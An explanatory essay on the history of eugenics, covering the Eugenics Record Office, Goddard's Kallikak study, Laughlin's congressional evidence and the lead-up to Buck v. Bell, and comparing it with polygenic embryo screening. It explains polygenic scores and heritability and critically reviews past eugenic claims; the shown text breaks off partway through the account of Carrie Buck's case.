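# Lessons from the eugenics era for AI-driven embryo selection and genetic prediction

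## What eugenics was and what embryo testing is

Eugenics was a programme to improve a population's heredity by influencing who has children. It began in Britain in the late nineteenth century as a proposed science, and between about 1900 and 1945 it grew into an international movement backed by laws. Under those laws, doctors in Germany and the United States alone sterilised more than 450,000 people.

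Polygenic embryo screening is a recent commercial service. Patients who have in vitro fertilisation (IVF) often end up with several embryos, and a handful of companies now offer to rank them by predicted disease risk and, in some cases, by predicted height or intelligence. The predictions come from statistical and machine-learning models trained on DNA from large numbers of adults. According to NPR's *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (May 2026), the companies have scored thousands of embryos for hundreds of prospective parents, and dozens, possibly hundreds, of babies have been born as a result. Critics and some defenders of the practice compare it with eugenics.

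### The word and the idea

Francis Galton, an English statistician and cousin of Charles Darwin, coined the word "eugenics" in the 1883 book *Inquiries into Human Faculty and Its Development*, from the Greek *eugenes*, "good in stock". Galton defined it in a footnote, which Karl Pearson's biography *Life of Francis Galton* reprints in full, as "the science of improving stock". It included "judicious mating" and any other influence that gave "the more suitable races or strains of blood" a better chance of prevailing over the less suitable.

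In the footnote, Galton thus assumes that some human stocks are more suitable than others, without explaining what they are suitable for or who is to judge. *Eugenics and Scientific Racism*, from the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), quotes a second definition of his, in which eugenics is the study of the "agencies under social control" that can improve or worsen the inborn qualities of a race, in body or in mind. Those agencies would include institutions and governments, which could act on this ranking of stocks.

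Eugenicists soon divided their work into two branches. The philosopher Robert Wilson, in *Eugenics* (2013), traces the division to the obstetrician Caleb Saleeby, who wrote in 1909 that one branch would "encourage the parenthood of the worthy" and the other "discourage the parenthood of the unworthy". The first branch, positive eugenics, included urging healthy, high-achieving people to have larger families. The second, negative eugenics, ranged from advice against marriage to segregation, sterilisation and, in Nazi Germany, killing.

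Wilson points out that whether eugenics is positive or negative is independent of whether it is voluntary or forced. For example, using a pamphlet to ask people with epilepsy to remain childless is negative eugenics, even though nobody is forced to comply. Positive and negative eugenics are also hard to separate in practice, since selecting for blue eyes means selecting against brown ones.

About 70% of the traits treated as unworthy in the sterilisation laws of American states and Canadian provinces concerned cognitive ability or mental health, according to the entry on eugenic thinking in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (OECS). The most frequent was "feeble-mindedness", a loose label of the period for intellectual disability.

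### From Galton to the last repeals

Most of the dates below come from the OECS entry and from NHGRI's *Eugenics*, a timeline that concentrates on the American movement.

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1869 | Galton publishes *Hereditary Genius*, which argues that high achievement runs in families |
| 1877 | Richard Dugdale publishes *The Jukes*, an American study of crime, poverty and disease as family traits |
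| 1883 | Galton coins "eugenics" |
| 1905 | The Society for Racial Hygiene, the first eugenics organisation, forms in Germany |
| 1907 | Indiana enacts the first sterilisation law to take effect; Pennsylvania's governor had vetoed one in 1905 |
| 1912 | More than 400 people attend the First International Eugenics Congress in London |
| 1929 | The first European sterilisation laws take effect, in Denmark and the Swiss canton of Vaud |
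| 1932 | The third and last international congress draws fewer than 100 delegates |
| 1933 | Germany passes its sterilisation law, under which doctors sterilise about 400,000 people before the war |
| Mid-1930s | More than 30 American states have sterilisation laws |
| 1974 | Virginia repeals its act of 1924 |
| 1979 | California repeals its law, after more than 20,000 sterilisations |
| 1983 | Oregon repeals its law |
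| 2003 | North Carolina repeals its remaining sterilisation statute |

NHGRI calls Oregon the last state to repeal its eugenics law, but according to NCpedia's *Eugenics legislation in North Carolina*, North Carolina's statute ended on 17 April 2003, twenty-six years after the legislature abolished the state's Eugenics Commission. Virginia also acted in two steps. Wording about "hereditary forms of mental illness" stayed in its state code until 1979, according to the University of Vermont's history of the law.

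By the early 1930s prominent American researchers, including the geneticist Thomas Hunt Morgan and the statistician Raymond Pearl, both former supporters of eugenics, were openly criticising its methods. But eugenics laws were not repealed for another forty years or more.

### How an IVF cycle produces embryos

In most natural cycles a woman's ovaries release one egg, but IVF depends on getting several. *In vitro fertilisation (IVF)*, a patient guide from Britain's fertility regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), describes the usual sequence. The patient takes hormones that stimulate the ovaries, often after other drugs have suppressed the natural cycle. Staff monitor the response with scans or blood tests, then collect the eggs under sedation or general anaesthetic, which takes about half an hour. In the laboratory they mix the eggs with sperm or, if the sperm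 are few or move poorly, inject a single sperm into each egg. Fertilised eggs develop for two to six days. An embryologist then chooses the embryo that looks strongest, transfers it to the womb and usually freezes the other good ones, because transferring two at once raises the chance of twins. An IVF cycle generally lasts four to six weeks.

Even in ordinary IVF, with no genetic test, someone chooses among the embryos based on how far each has expanded and how good its cells look under a microscope.

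The amount of choice depends on the number of embryos, which is often small. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening in best-prognosis preimplantation genetic testing*, studied 310 cycles at a hospital in Changsha, China, that yielded 1,722 embryos, or between five and six per cycle. Although these patients had good prospects, only 55% of the cycles left three or more embryos fit for transfer after testing.

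### The established embryo tests

Preimplantation genetic testing (PGT) means examining an embryo's DNA before transfer to the uterus. It dates from the early 1990s, according to *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)* (2025), by the ethics committee of the American Society for Reproductive Medicine (ASRM), the main US professional body in the field. Doctors first used it to find single-gene diseases such as cystic fibrosis, and to determine sex so that families with diseases carried on the X chromosome could avoid having affected sons. Today an embryologist typically removes a few cells on day five or six from the outer layer that would become the placenta, and a laboratory analyses them.

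The test for single-gene disease is called PGT-M (M for monogenic). It is for people with a serious inherited disease in the family, and the laboratory knows beforehand which gene to examine. If one parent carries a single copy of the variant that causes Huntington's disease, each embryo has a one-in-two chance of inheriting it, and the test shows which embryos have it. In Britain, patients can use PGT-M to avoid more than 2,000 conditions, according to the HFEA's *Approved PGT-M and PTT conditions*.

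PGT-A counts an embryo's chromosomes. An embryo with a missing or extra chromosome (an aneuploid embryo) is less likely to develop into a baby, and if it does, the child may have a genetic condition such as Down syndrome. A related test, PGT-SR, checks for chromosome segments that have moved or are missing, and is used mostly when a parent carries such a rearrangement.

PGT-A also shows that an accurate test is not necessarily a useful one. The technique is mostly very accurate, yet HFEA's *Pre-implantation genetic testing for aneuploidy (PGT-A)* rates it red, the worst of five grades, for improving most patients' chances of having a baby. Testing often reduces the number of embryos available for transfer, and some of the rejected embryos might have developed normally, since a biopsy can pick up abnormal cells from an embryo that is partly healthy. The HFEA rates the test green for reducing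 miscarriage. Clinicians use the term "clinical utility" for whether using a test leads to better outcomes.

Polygenic embryo screening, or PGT-P, covers conditions and traits such as heart disease, type 1 diabetes and height, to which hundreds or thousands of places in the genome each contribute a little. The laboratory adds up these contributions and reports a score for each embryo. The scores rank the embryos against one another but cannot show that any of them will be free of a condition. Because everybody has a score, the possible market extends well beyond families with a known genetic disease. ASRM advises against offering PGT-P to patients at present.

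### From variants to a score

The human genome is a sequence of about three billion chemical letters, nearly identical in any two people. A variant is a place in the sequence where people differ, for example where some have an A and others a G. People inherit one copy of the genome from each parent, so a person can carry zero, one or two copies of a given letter at that place.

A genome-wide association study (GWAS) tests very many genetic variants in many people for statistical association with a trait. If people with breast cancer carry the A slightly more often than people without it, the A gets a small positive weight. The study does not show whether or how the variant affects the disease.

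A polygenic score uses those weights. For each variant, the analyst multiplies the number of copies by the weight, and then adds up the results:

score = (weight₁ × copies₁) + (weight₂ × copies₂) + … + (weightₙ × copiesₙ)

Take an invented disease with three variants and two embryos from the same parents.

| Variant | Weight per copy | Copies in embryo A | Copies in embryo B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.10 | 2 | 1 |
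| 2 | −0.05 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | +0.20 | 0 | 1 |

Embryo A scores 0.20 − 0.05 + 0 = 0.15. Embryo B scores 0.10 + 0 + 0.20 = 0.30. For a disease the weights are usually logarithms of odds, so a gap of 0.15 means B's odds of the disease are about 16% higher than A's (e^0.15 ≈ 1.16). If A's risk were 10%, B's would be about 11.4%. Companies often convert the score into a percentile, its rank within a reference group, which can make a modest difference in risk look large.

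Real scores work the same way with more terms. Wang and colleagues tested breast cancer scores of up to 313 variants on 74 women with the disease and 110 of their sisters without it. The best score had an AUROC of 0.60, which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy woman from the sample. A coin toss would give 0.50. In their simulation of embryo selection, picking the embryo with the lowest score instead of the best-looking one lowered the average score by 12 percentile points. The study could not measure how many cancers this would prevent, if any.

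GWAS results call for caution partly because, as Martschenko and Trejo explain in *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits*, people who are genetically alike also tend to live in the same regions and share social and economic circumstances. A variant that is common in prosperous districts can therefore be given weight in predicting school success even if it has no effect on the brain. Comparing siblings removes most of this distortion, because they grow up in the same household.

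The accuracy of a score also depends on ancestry, meaning the populations a person's forebears came from, which leave recognisable patterns of variants. A GWAS often identifies a variant that only lies near the one with a biological effect, and the variants that people inherit together differ somewhat between populations. Weights from one population may therefore work poorly in another. ASRM notes that most of the data behind embryo scores come from adults of Western European descent, so predictions are less reliable for other families.

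### What heritability measures

Companies and critics alike quote heritability, and both can easily misread it. Plant and animal breeders needed the statistic first: *Genes, culture, and scientific racism* dates the term to the 1930s, when it served to estimate how far milk yield or seed production would respond to selective breeding. It is the share of the differences in a trait, within one population and environment, that is associated with genetic differences. As a formula:

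heritability = variance due to genetic differences ÷ total variance of the trait

Heritability is the share of a trait's variance (how widely its values spread around their average) that is associated with genetic differences within a population. *Open problems in human trait genetics* cites heritability estimates of about 70% for height and 25% for a fluid intelligence score among white British people, and 80% for schizophrenia among Danish twins. Many such estimates come from comparing identical twins with non-identical twins, who share about half as much of the DNA that varies between people. The simplest method doubles the difference between the two groups' correlations. If identical twins' scores on a test correlate at 0.8 and non-identical twins' at 0.5, the estimate is 2 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.6, or 60%.

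Heritability describes differences between people and does not directly show how much genes matter to any one person. *Genes, Heritability, 'Race', and Intelligence* uses the example of fingers. Genes direct the growth of five fingers, but much of the variation in the number of fingers people have comes from accidents with machinery, so a trait that depends heavily on genes can have a low heritability.

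A highly heritable trait can still change. Suppose genetic differences account for 8 units of variance in a test score and environmental differences for 2, so heritability is 80%. If a better school system raises every child's score by ten points, the spread stays the same and heritability is still 80%. If environments instead become more unequal, and their contribution to the variance rises from 2 units to 8, heritability falls to 50% with no change in anyone's genes. *Understanding the effects of education through the lens of biology* describes work on young children in which the heritability of IQ rose as their environments became more alike. *Genetics and Learning* reports that it also varies with age, from 0.22 in early childhood to more than 0.8 in adulthood.

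The inference from individuals to groups fails for a related reason. The geneticist Richard Lewontin asked readers to imagine two handfuls of seed from one mixed sack, the first sown in rich soil and the second in poor soil. Within each plot the soil is the same for every plant, so all the differences in height are genetic and heritability is 100%. But the difference between the plots' averages comes entirely from the soil. Likewise, a high heritability of IQ within one population is not evidence that a gap between two populations is genetic.

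A trait's heritability is different from the accuracy of a score that predicts it. A trait may be 80% heritable while the variants researchers have found so far predict only a small part of it. ASRM says polygenic risk scores account for 5% to 10% of clinical variation.

### Six questions for every case

The same six questions apply to a state sterilisation board and to a company that scores embryos, although the two differ in their powers, their methods and the people they affect.

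1. **What was predicted, and on what evidence?** Eugenicists forecast the character of children whom nobody had yet conceived. Embryo scores are also forecasts, and in either case one can ask how the forecasters collected their data and how often they were right.
2. **Who decided which traits were unwanted?** It might be a legislature or a doctor. With embryo scoring, a company draws up the list of traits and parents choose from it.
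3. **Who had to approve?** Some practices needed a court order or a regulator's licence; others needed only a willing customer and a laboratory.
4. **Who could object?** A right of appeal on paper is worth little to a person who has no independent lawyer, or who does not know what the doctors intend.
5. **Who checked the results?** The check has to come from somebody other than the forecaster, and it may be slow. For diseases of later life, ASRM observes, nobody can know how well an embryo's score predicted until decades after the birth.
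6. **What stopped it?** Possible answers include a court, a repeal, a loss of funding and a change in scientific opinion. In some cases nothing has.

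## The Eugenics Record Office: family records as scientific evidence, 1910 to 1939

Much of the American evidence that poverty, crime and low intelligence were hereditary came from the Eugenics Record Office, a research institute at Cold Spring Harbor on Long Island, New York. Charles Davenport, a Harvard-trained biologist, opened it in October 1910 with money from Mary Harriman, the widow of a railway magnate. For the next 29 years its staff and volunteers collected family histories, charted them and searched the charts for patterns of inheritance.

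Davenport had in mind the pattern of inheritance that Gregor Mendel found in his experiments with peas, which biologists had rediscovered in 1900. Mendel's laws made exact predictions. A recessive trait appears only in someone with two copies of the variant that causes it. Someone with one copy is a carrier and doesn't have the trait. On average, a quarter of the children of two carriers have the trait. If both parents have it, all their children should too. Albinism roughly follows this pattern, and Davenport believed that feeble-mindedness did as well.

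### From gossip to pedigree

Each summer the office trained college students as field workers. *At a Glance* (Ceccon, 2024) describes an exercise from the 1911 course in which students analysed the Jukes, the New York family in Richard Dugdale's 1877 study, and calculated a numerical "index of conformity" for qualities such as temperament, "remembering" and "domestic arts". The exercise assumed that each quality followed Mendel's laws, which the students' field work should have tested.

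Field workers often had little to go on except local memory. Allen (2011), in *Eugenics and Modern Biology*, a history of the movement's critics, gives the example of Anna Wendt Finlayson, who studied the Dacks, a family of Irish descent in western Pennsylvania. She never met William Dack, who had died almost fifty years earlier, but recorded that a few old settlers remembered him as a "peculiar, silly old fellow" who drank and stole sheep. She did meet James Dack, whom neighbours called "Rotten Jimmy" because of the ulcers on his legs, and judged from his conversation that he had a "child-like mind". The office used such descriptions to draw a pedigree and propose Mendelian explanations for it. Nobody outside the office had to approve these classifications.

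*The Study of Human Heredity* (1911), the office's manual by Davenport, Laughlin and colleagues, set out which relatives workers should trace. If a trait never appeared in children unless a parent showed it, workers were to follow the direct line back as far as possible and give less attention to other relatives. The expected pattern of inheritance therefore influenced where they looked for evidence.

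The office also collected material through questionnaires. Members of the public filled in family forms voluntarily, and Harry Laughlin, the office's superintendent, sent hundreds to college students. One appeal for information listed red hair, gout, cancer and cleft palate among the conditions of interest. Allen points out that the quality of the answers depended on how much each student knew about their relatives, at a time when few people had medical records.

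*The trait book* (Davenport, 1912), a 52-page guide, gave workers categories for sorting this material. In its opening lines, reproduced by the bookseller Blackwell's, Davenport advises studying human traits one at a time but concedes that only breeding experiments can reveal the true units of heredity. Since nobody could run such experiments on people, he settled for a "rough analysis into fairly simple traits".

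Davenport's work on "shiftlessness", roughly laziness or fecklessness, started from Dugdale's short notes on the Jukes. Some of these notes rested on the opinions of distant relatives, and the Jukes were not a single family, since Dugdale had put 42 surnames under one invented name. Ceccon compares Davenport's published pedigree with a draft in the archive. In the draft, Davenport graded each person as shiftless, somewhat shiftless or not shiftless, then turned the grades into Mendelian symbols. He published the symbols without explaining how he had assigned them.

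In the last step, inference, the investigators classed two apparently normal parents as carriers if they had a feeble-minded child, then searched the family history for ancestors they could call feeble-minded. This let almost any family fit the theory. But one prediction could still fail, namely that two feeble-minded parents would have only feeble-minded children. Davenport and the physician David Weeks reported in 1911 that it held, based on 177 pedigrees from a New Jersey institution for people with epilepsy. A review, *A First Study of Inheritance of Epilepsy* (1912), cites 35 such couples with 142 known children, all feeble-minded.

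In 1913 David Heron, a statistician at Karl Pearson's laboratory in London, checked the office's published tables. The Legacies of Eugenics project's *Heron (1913) Mendelism and the Problem of Mental Defect* summarises his results. Among the children of two "defective" parents, Heron counted 10 exceptions to the theory in 112 cases in one set and 15 in 22 in another. Some people listed as having "died early" had married and had twelve children. He also objected that field workers had instructions to "make a special search" for the relatives the theory required.

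Arthur Estabrook, one of the office's first trainees, tested criminality in a similar way when he restudied the Jukes in 1915. If criminality were recessive, two criminal parents should have had only criminal children, but some of these couples had children who were not criminals. Estabrook concluded that the inherited trait was feeble-mindedness, which led to crime, and added that he regarded every Juke criminal he had known as mentally defective. This claim was harder to refute because it relied on Estabrook's own diagnoses of feeble-mindedness, whereas convictions were a matter of record.

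Davenport applied the method widely. In 1916 he published pedigrees of pellagra, a disease caused by a lack of niacin in the diet. In 1919 he described love of the sea as a recessive trait in the families of naval officers.

### Goddard's Kallikaks and the intelligence test

Henry Goddard, who co-wrote the 1911 manual, was a psychologist at a training school for feeble-minded children in Vineland, New Jersey. His book *The Kallikak Family* (1912), which became as famous as the Jukes study, traced the ancestry of a girl at the school back to a Revolutionary War soldier whom he called Martin Kallikak. By Goddard's account, the soldier had a son with a feeble-minded barmaid and later married a respectable woman. Goddard counted 480 descendants of the barmaid and judged 143 of them feeble-minded and 46 normal, with the rest unknown or doubtful. He found 496 descendants of the wife and judged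 nearly all of them normal.

Goddard treated this as a natural experiment in which one man had children with two women of different heredity. But the two lines also differed in wealth, schooling and social position, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of heredity. The diagnoses were also weak, because field workers classified many people they had never met, including a barmaid who had lived more than a century earlier.

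For living subjects, Goddard had a seemingly better method, the graded tasks that the French psychologist Alfred Binet had designed to find schoolchildren who needed extra teaching. The test gave a "mental age", the age at which an average child could do the same tasks. Goddard brought it to America and introduced the term "moron" for adults with a mental age of about eight to twelve. Binet's test could rank children, but it could not show why one did worse than another. Its scores were also continuous, so Goddard had to choose a cutoff to get the two classes that inheritance through a single Mendelian gene required. Pearson and Gustav Jaederholm objected to this in 1914. According to the Legacies of Eugenics project, they used mental tests to argue that there was no sharp break between defect and normal ability.

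American reviewers were less critical. Goddard's next book, published in 1914, included pedigrees of 327 children at Vineland, and the editor of the Journal of Heredity considered them complete enough for readers to draw their own conclusions. In *Feeble-Mindedness; Its Cause and Consequences*, the medical reviewer Duggan (1915) repeated as fact the claims that half of all paupers were feeble-minded and that 2% of schoolchildren were morons.

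During the First World War, psychologists tested about 1.7 million army recruits. Carl Brigham of Princeton found in 1923 that immigrants who had lived longer in the United States scored higher, and concluded that the quality of immigrants had been declining for decades. The journalist Walter Lippmann pointed to a stronger correlation, between scores and years of schooling. Allen notes that Lippmann criticized the psychologists for not making this comparison themselves, though he knew it did not prove that schooling was the cause. Goddard and Brigham later withdrew their main claims.

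### How slowly selection removes a recessive trait

Even if Davenport and Goddard had been right that a single recessive variant caused feeble-mindedness, sterilising everyone who had the trait would have left most copies of the variant in the population, because healthy carriers had them.

Let q be the variant's frequency, meaning its share of all copies of the gene in the population. If people mate at random, q² of them have two copies and show the trait, and 2q(1−q) are carriers. With q = 0.1, 1% of people show the trait and 18% carry it. If none of those who show it have children, the next generation gets the variant only from carriers, who pass it on half the time. The new frequency is

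q₁ = q(1−q) ÷ (1−q²) = q ÷ (1+q)

and repeating the step for n generations gives

qₙ = q ÷ (1+nq)

| Generations | Frequency of the variant | People showing the trait |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 1% |
| 1 | 0.091 | 0.83% |
| 3 | 0.077 | 0.59% |
| 10 | 0.050 | 0.25% |
| 22 | 0.031 | 0.1% |
| 90 | 0.010 | 0.01% |
| 306 | 0.003 | 0.001% |

If nobody with a recessive trait had children, a variant with a starting frequency of 0.1 would take ten generations, or about 250 years, to halve in frequency, and the trait would fall from 1% of people to 0.25%. From a starting frequency of 0.01, halving would take a hundred generations. It takes longer for rarer variants because a smaller share of their copies are in people who show the trait. That share is 10% when the variant's frequency is 0.1, but only 1% when it is 0.01.

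The mathematics behind this was available by about 1910, from work by Godfrey Hardy and Wilhelm Weinberg. In 1917 the Harvard geneticist Edward East drew attention to hidden carriers, and Reginald Punnett, professor of genetics at Cambridge, did the calculation. *Defective data* (Aylward and McGuire, 2025) gives his figures: 22 generations for the frequency to fall from one person in 100 to one in 1,000, another 68 to reach one in 10,000, and 216 more to reach one in 100,000, or about 8,000 years altogether. Punnett was himself a eugenicist, and at the London congress of 1912 he had recommended feeble-mindedness as a promising target for elimination by segregation (Aylward, Fairbanks and colleagues, 2026, *Eugenics and the Genetics Society*).

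Opponents of sterilisation used the calculation, and in 1924 the statistician Ronald Fisher answered it for British eugenicists. He said that on Punnett's own assumptions, the number of people affected would fall by 17.4% in one generation and by more than 40% in three. Both figures follow from the formula, as the first rows of the table show. Fisher also argued that feeble-minded people tended to marry one another, which would concentrate the variant in people whom sterilisation could reach and speed up the decline.

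Fisher's arithmetic was as sound as Punnett's, but the 17.4% depends on the starting frequency. With q = 0.01, the fall in the first generation would be about 2%. Both men also assumed a single recessive variant. Britain's Eugenics Society distributed thousands of copies of Fisher's article and made the figure central to its 1930 campaign for a sterilisation law. The psychiatrist Alfred Tredgold called it an "absurdity". In his experience, only about 5% of people certified as mentally deficient had parents who were also certified. The single-gene model with q = 0.1 and random mating predicts that 19% would have at least one affected parent. Certification missed some parents, but 5% is far below 19%. By the end of 1930 the society had dropped the number from its pamphlets, and Parliament rejected its bill in July 1931.

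### Money, standing and the evidence to Congress

The office's influence owed much to its backers. According to the office's own *Notes on the history of the Eugenics Record Office*, Harriman gave it to the Carnegie Institution of Washington, one of the richest American research foundations, with an endowment of $500,000. The institution took over in January 1918. Rockefeller philanthropies also supported eugenics. Davenport had taught at Harvard and Chicago and belonged to the National Academy of Sciences. Universities taught eugenics too, and Harvard University Press printed the zoologist William Castle's textbook *Genetics and Eugenics* five times between 1916 and 1921. Castle did not simply repeat the office's views, though, and attributed the Jukes' troubles mainly to environment and intermarriage.

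This standing helped Laughlin, who also drafted a model sterilisation law, become the expert on eugenics for the House Committee on Immigration and Naturalization. In November 1922 he presented the committee with a study of crime among immigrants, for which he had asked prison superintendents in 1921 to list their inmates by nationality. He divided each nationality's share of prisoners by its share of the general population, so a ratio above 1.0 meant more prisoners than expected. Northern Europeans had ratios at or below 1.0, while southern and eastern Europeans had ratios well above it. Laughlin attributed the difference to heredity.

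Joseph Gilman, of the University of Pittsburgh's business school, took the study apart in 1924. Allen reports the main objections:

- Laughlin had not corrected for age or sex. Prisons held twelve times as many men as women, mostly young men, and immigrant groups included many men who had come ahead of their families.
- The prisoners were those of 1921, but the population figures came from the census of 1910. If a group had grown from 1% to 2% of the population in between, and committed crimes at exactly the average rate, this method would give it a ratio of 2.0.
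- Prisons in the north-east, where European immigrants were concentrated, had answered more often than others, while the census covered the whole country.

Laughlin defended the older census figures as the fairer comparison, saying that immigrants took some time to be arrested and imprisoned. That delay might justify some adjustment, but hardly one of eleven years for every group. Even a correct ratio would have measured only imprisonment, which poverty and policing also affect.

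The zoologist Herbert Jennings of Johns Hopkins University submitted written testimony against Laughlin's claims. Congress nevertheless passed the Immigration Act of 1924, whose national quotas sharply cut arrivals from southern and eastern Europe. Ludmerer, in *Genetics and American Society* (1972), judges that genetic theories were essential but only one of several important factors, so the act was not Laughlin's work alone.

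### The critics, and why they had little effect

By then the scientific case against the office was strong. In 1916 the anthropologist Franz Boas complained that eugenicists assumed traits were hereditary before finding out whether they were. Jennings wrote in 1924 that the idea of one gene for each trait was dead, and that the same genes could produce very different results under different conditions.

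The next year, Thomas Hunt Morgan, whose work on fruit flies had made him the leading American geneticist, published a critique in *Evolution and Genetics*. Morgan (1925) called it "extravagant" to claim that a single Mendelian factor caused feeble-mindedness when nobody could say where the condition began and ended, or how much of it was due to syphilis. He also objected that the relatives in pedigrees of degenerate families had grown up in conditions that "might swamp a family of average persons". Parents pass on homes and habits as well as genes, and a pedigree does not separate their effects. Geneticists now compare siblings to deal with much the same problem in polygenic scores. Morgan thought social reform might be the quicker remedy for at least part of the trouble. He did not rule out genetic differences in ability, or some benefit from eliminating a few extreme disorders, but said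 the evidence did not yet exist.

The statistician Raymond Pearl attacked the movement in a popular magazine in 1927. The British geneticist J. B. S. Haldane wrote that many deeds done in America "in the name of eugenics" had about as much basis in science as the Inquisition had in the gospels. The historian Daniel Kevles took the title of *In the Name of Eugenics* (1985) from that line.

Heron and Pearson therefore found most of the errors without the help of later genetics. Spencer and Paul (1998), in *The failure of a scientific critique*, point out that the two men had done so by 1914, and ask why it made so little difference. Part of the answer may be their reputation and aims. Pearson's school was known for its doubts about Mendel, and American geneticists, who were finding Mendel's laws very fruitful, could see the attack as part of an old quarrel. Heron was also defending eugenics,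 which he feared careless work would discredit, so his pamphlet gave opponents of the movement little to use.

Other scientists did not object publicly. Morgan resigned from a committee of the American Breeders' Association in 1915 because it claimed more than it could justify scientifically, but he said so in a private letter to Davenport. Allen finds that several colleagues did the same, which left the public thinking that geneticists approved. Personal regard for Davenport probably played a part, since Ludmerer describes him as a kind man whom even Morgan respected. Ludmerer also writes that Laughlin was a laughing-stock among many biologists, but a congressman had no easy way of knowing this.

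Most of the public criticism by well-known geneticists came after 1925, too late for the immigration debate. It did not persuade Davenport or Laughlin. It also failed to reach many schools, where biology textbooks still included eugenic ideas in the 1940s and 1950s.

### The Carnegie review and the closure

The critics had more success with the office's funder, the Carnegie Institution. In 1923 its president, John Merriam, asked Morgan, Pearl and others about the work at Cold Spring Harbor, and they told him that most of it was second or third rate. Merriam kept funding the office, but in 1930 he sent a visiting committee, which criticised Davenport and Laughlin for relying on field workers' subjective judgements.

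A second review, in 1935, was harsher. Its members observed that hardly any publications had come from the records, and that the office was spending a disproportionate amount of time and money on "a futile system for indexing" material that might never be of value. One member, the Columbia geneticist L. C. Dunn, was milder about the archive in a letter to President Merriam on 3 July 1935. He considered it pioneering and the only unique part of the laboratory, but wrote that techniques of measurement and diagnosis had since improved, and that individual researchers in universities could probably get much the same results.

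The office had run for 25 years before a formal review assessed whether its main product, the index, was useful. It stayed open for four more years. The institution renamed it the Genetics Record Office in July 1939 and closed it on 31 December. Allen attributes the closure to the 1935 report, Davenport's retirement in 1934 and Laughlin's failing health, but is unsure how much the wider scientific criticism contributed.

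The office's files went to an institute of human genetics at the University of Minnesota, which kept them until it closed in 1991. Congress did not abolish the national immigration quotas until 1965.

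## Buck v. Bell: how the courts approved a sterilisation law

In 1927 the US Supreme Court allowed Virginia to sterilise Carrie Buck, a young woman whom the state had confined as feeble-minded. Virginia's law had more safeguards than most earlier ones, giving Buck written notice, a guardian, a hearing and a right of appeal. Officials followed every step, and she also had a lawyer. But the operation depended on the prediction that her children would be defective, which nobody independent ever tested.

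### Why the first laws failed

Indiana's 1907 sterilisation law covered inmates of state institutions. Two outside surgeons could sterilise an inmate if they, the institution's physician and its managers all thought the inmate could not improve and should not have children. The law did not provide for a hearing. It fell out of use in 1909, and the state's supreme court struck it down in 1921.

*Eugenical Sterilization in the United States* (Laughlin, 1922) listed every sterilisation law to date. Fifteen states had passed one, and courts in eight of them had ruled on it. Only Washington's law was upheld, as a punishment for rapists and habitual criminals. Between 1913 and 1921, courts ruled against the laws of New Jersey, Iowa, New York, Michigan, Nevada, Indiana and Oregon, although the US Supreme Court set aside the Iowa ruling because the state had meanwhile replaced its law.

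*Three Generations, No Imbeciles* (Lombardo, 1985) describes the two main objections to sterilisation laws. The first was that some laws, including Indiana's, denied due process because they lacked procedural safeguards. The second was that others denied equal protection because they applied only to people in institutions. Pennsylvania's governor, William Sproul, made the second objection when he vetoed a bill in 1921. He reasoned that if the aim was to prevent births, people at large were a greater danger than people who were locked up. He also warned that many others might be "undesirable citizens in the opinion of the majority of a Legislature".

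A skilled drafter could answer the procedural objection by adding procedures. Some state judges had also doubted the science, and redrafting could not resolve those doubts.

### Laughlin's model and Virginia's act

*Harry Laughlin's "Model Eugenical Sterilization Law"*, by the historian Wellerstein, reprints the model law that Harry Laughlin of the Eugenics Record Office included in his 1922 book. The law covered ten "socially inadequate" classes, including the blind, the deaf, orphans and the homeless, whether or not they lived in institutions. A person qualified for sterilisation if at least a quarter of their possible children would probably be socially inadequate through heredity, or if at least half would carry a gene for such a defect without showing it. The second test could apply to healthy carriers of a recessive variant, who greatly outnumber the people with the trait.

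Virginia's act had a more local origin. Albert Priddy, superintendent of the Virginia Colony for Epileptics and Feebleminded, began sterilising women there in 1916 under a vague law that allowed "moral, medical and surgical treatment". They included Willie Mallory and her daughter Jessie, whom the police had taken from their Richmond home while Willie's husband was away at work. Willie later testified that the examining doctor asked whether she could tell if there was salt in the bread, then said, "I can't get that woman in". A probation officer suggested writing that she was "unable to control her nerves".

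Mallory sued Priddy for $5,000. Priddy told the court that the operation was medically necessary and that she had asked for it, and the jury found for him. But according to a later account, the judge warned him to stop sterilising people until the law changed, and other superintendents stopped too. Priddy told his board that the case had shown "the importance of complying with every technical requirement of law".

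Priddy's friend Aubrey Strode, a lawyer and former state senator, drafted the new law. It passed partly because Virginia was short of money, and sterilised inmates could leave the institutions and support themselves. Strode took some of Laughlin's language for the Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to provide for the sexual sterilization of inmates* (1924), but changed much of the procedure.

| | Laughlin's model law, 1922 | Virginia's act, 1924 |
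|---|---|---|
| People covered | Ten classes, in or out of institutions | Inmates of five state institutions with "hereditary forms" of insanity, idiocy, imbecility, feeble-mindedness or epilepsy |
| Who proposes the operation | A State Eugenicist trained in heredity | The superintendent of the inmate's institution |
| Who decides first | A court, with a jury of six if either side asks | The institution's own board of directors |
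| Test of heredity | A quarter of possible children affected, or half of them carriers | "By the laws of heredity", the "probable potential parent of socially inadequate offspring" |
| Help for the inmate | A lawyer at state expense, if needed | A guardian, whom the institution pays up to $25, and a right to a lawyer |
| Appeal | A new trial | To the county circuit court, then to the state's highest court if it agrees to hear the case |
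| Later checks | The Eugenicist follows up sterilised people | None |

Laughlin's proposed State Eugenicist would hardly have been a neutral expert, but he would have had to give a court the evidence for his opinion on heredity. Virginia's act only required the superintendent to swear to the facts and the grounds of his opinion "to the best of his knowledge and belief". Its preamble also declared that experience had shown heredity to be important in insanity, epilepsy and crime.

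### The evidence against Carrie Buck

In August 1924 the Colony's board approved eighteen sterilisations but, at Priddy's suggestion, postponed them until Strode could arrange a test case. Priddy chose Carrie Buck, aged eighteen, for the case. She had arrived at the Colony that June, ten weeks after giving birth to a daughter, Vivian. Carrie's mother, Emma, was already a patient there.

Strode had to show that the supposed defect was hereditary, and he relied on evidence about three generations of the family. Priddy testified that Emma had a mental age of almost eight and Carrie one of nine. On the scale then in use, this made both of them "morons", a higher grade than "imbeciles". The evidence about Vivian was a remark by Caroline Wilhelm, a social worker, that the seven-month-old baby was "not quite normal".

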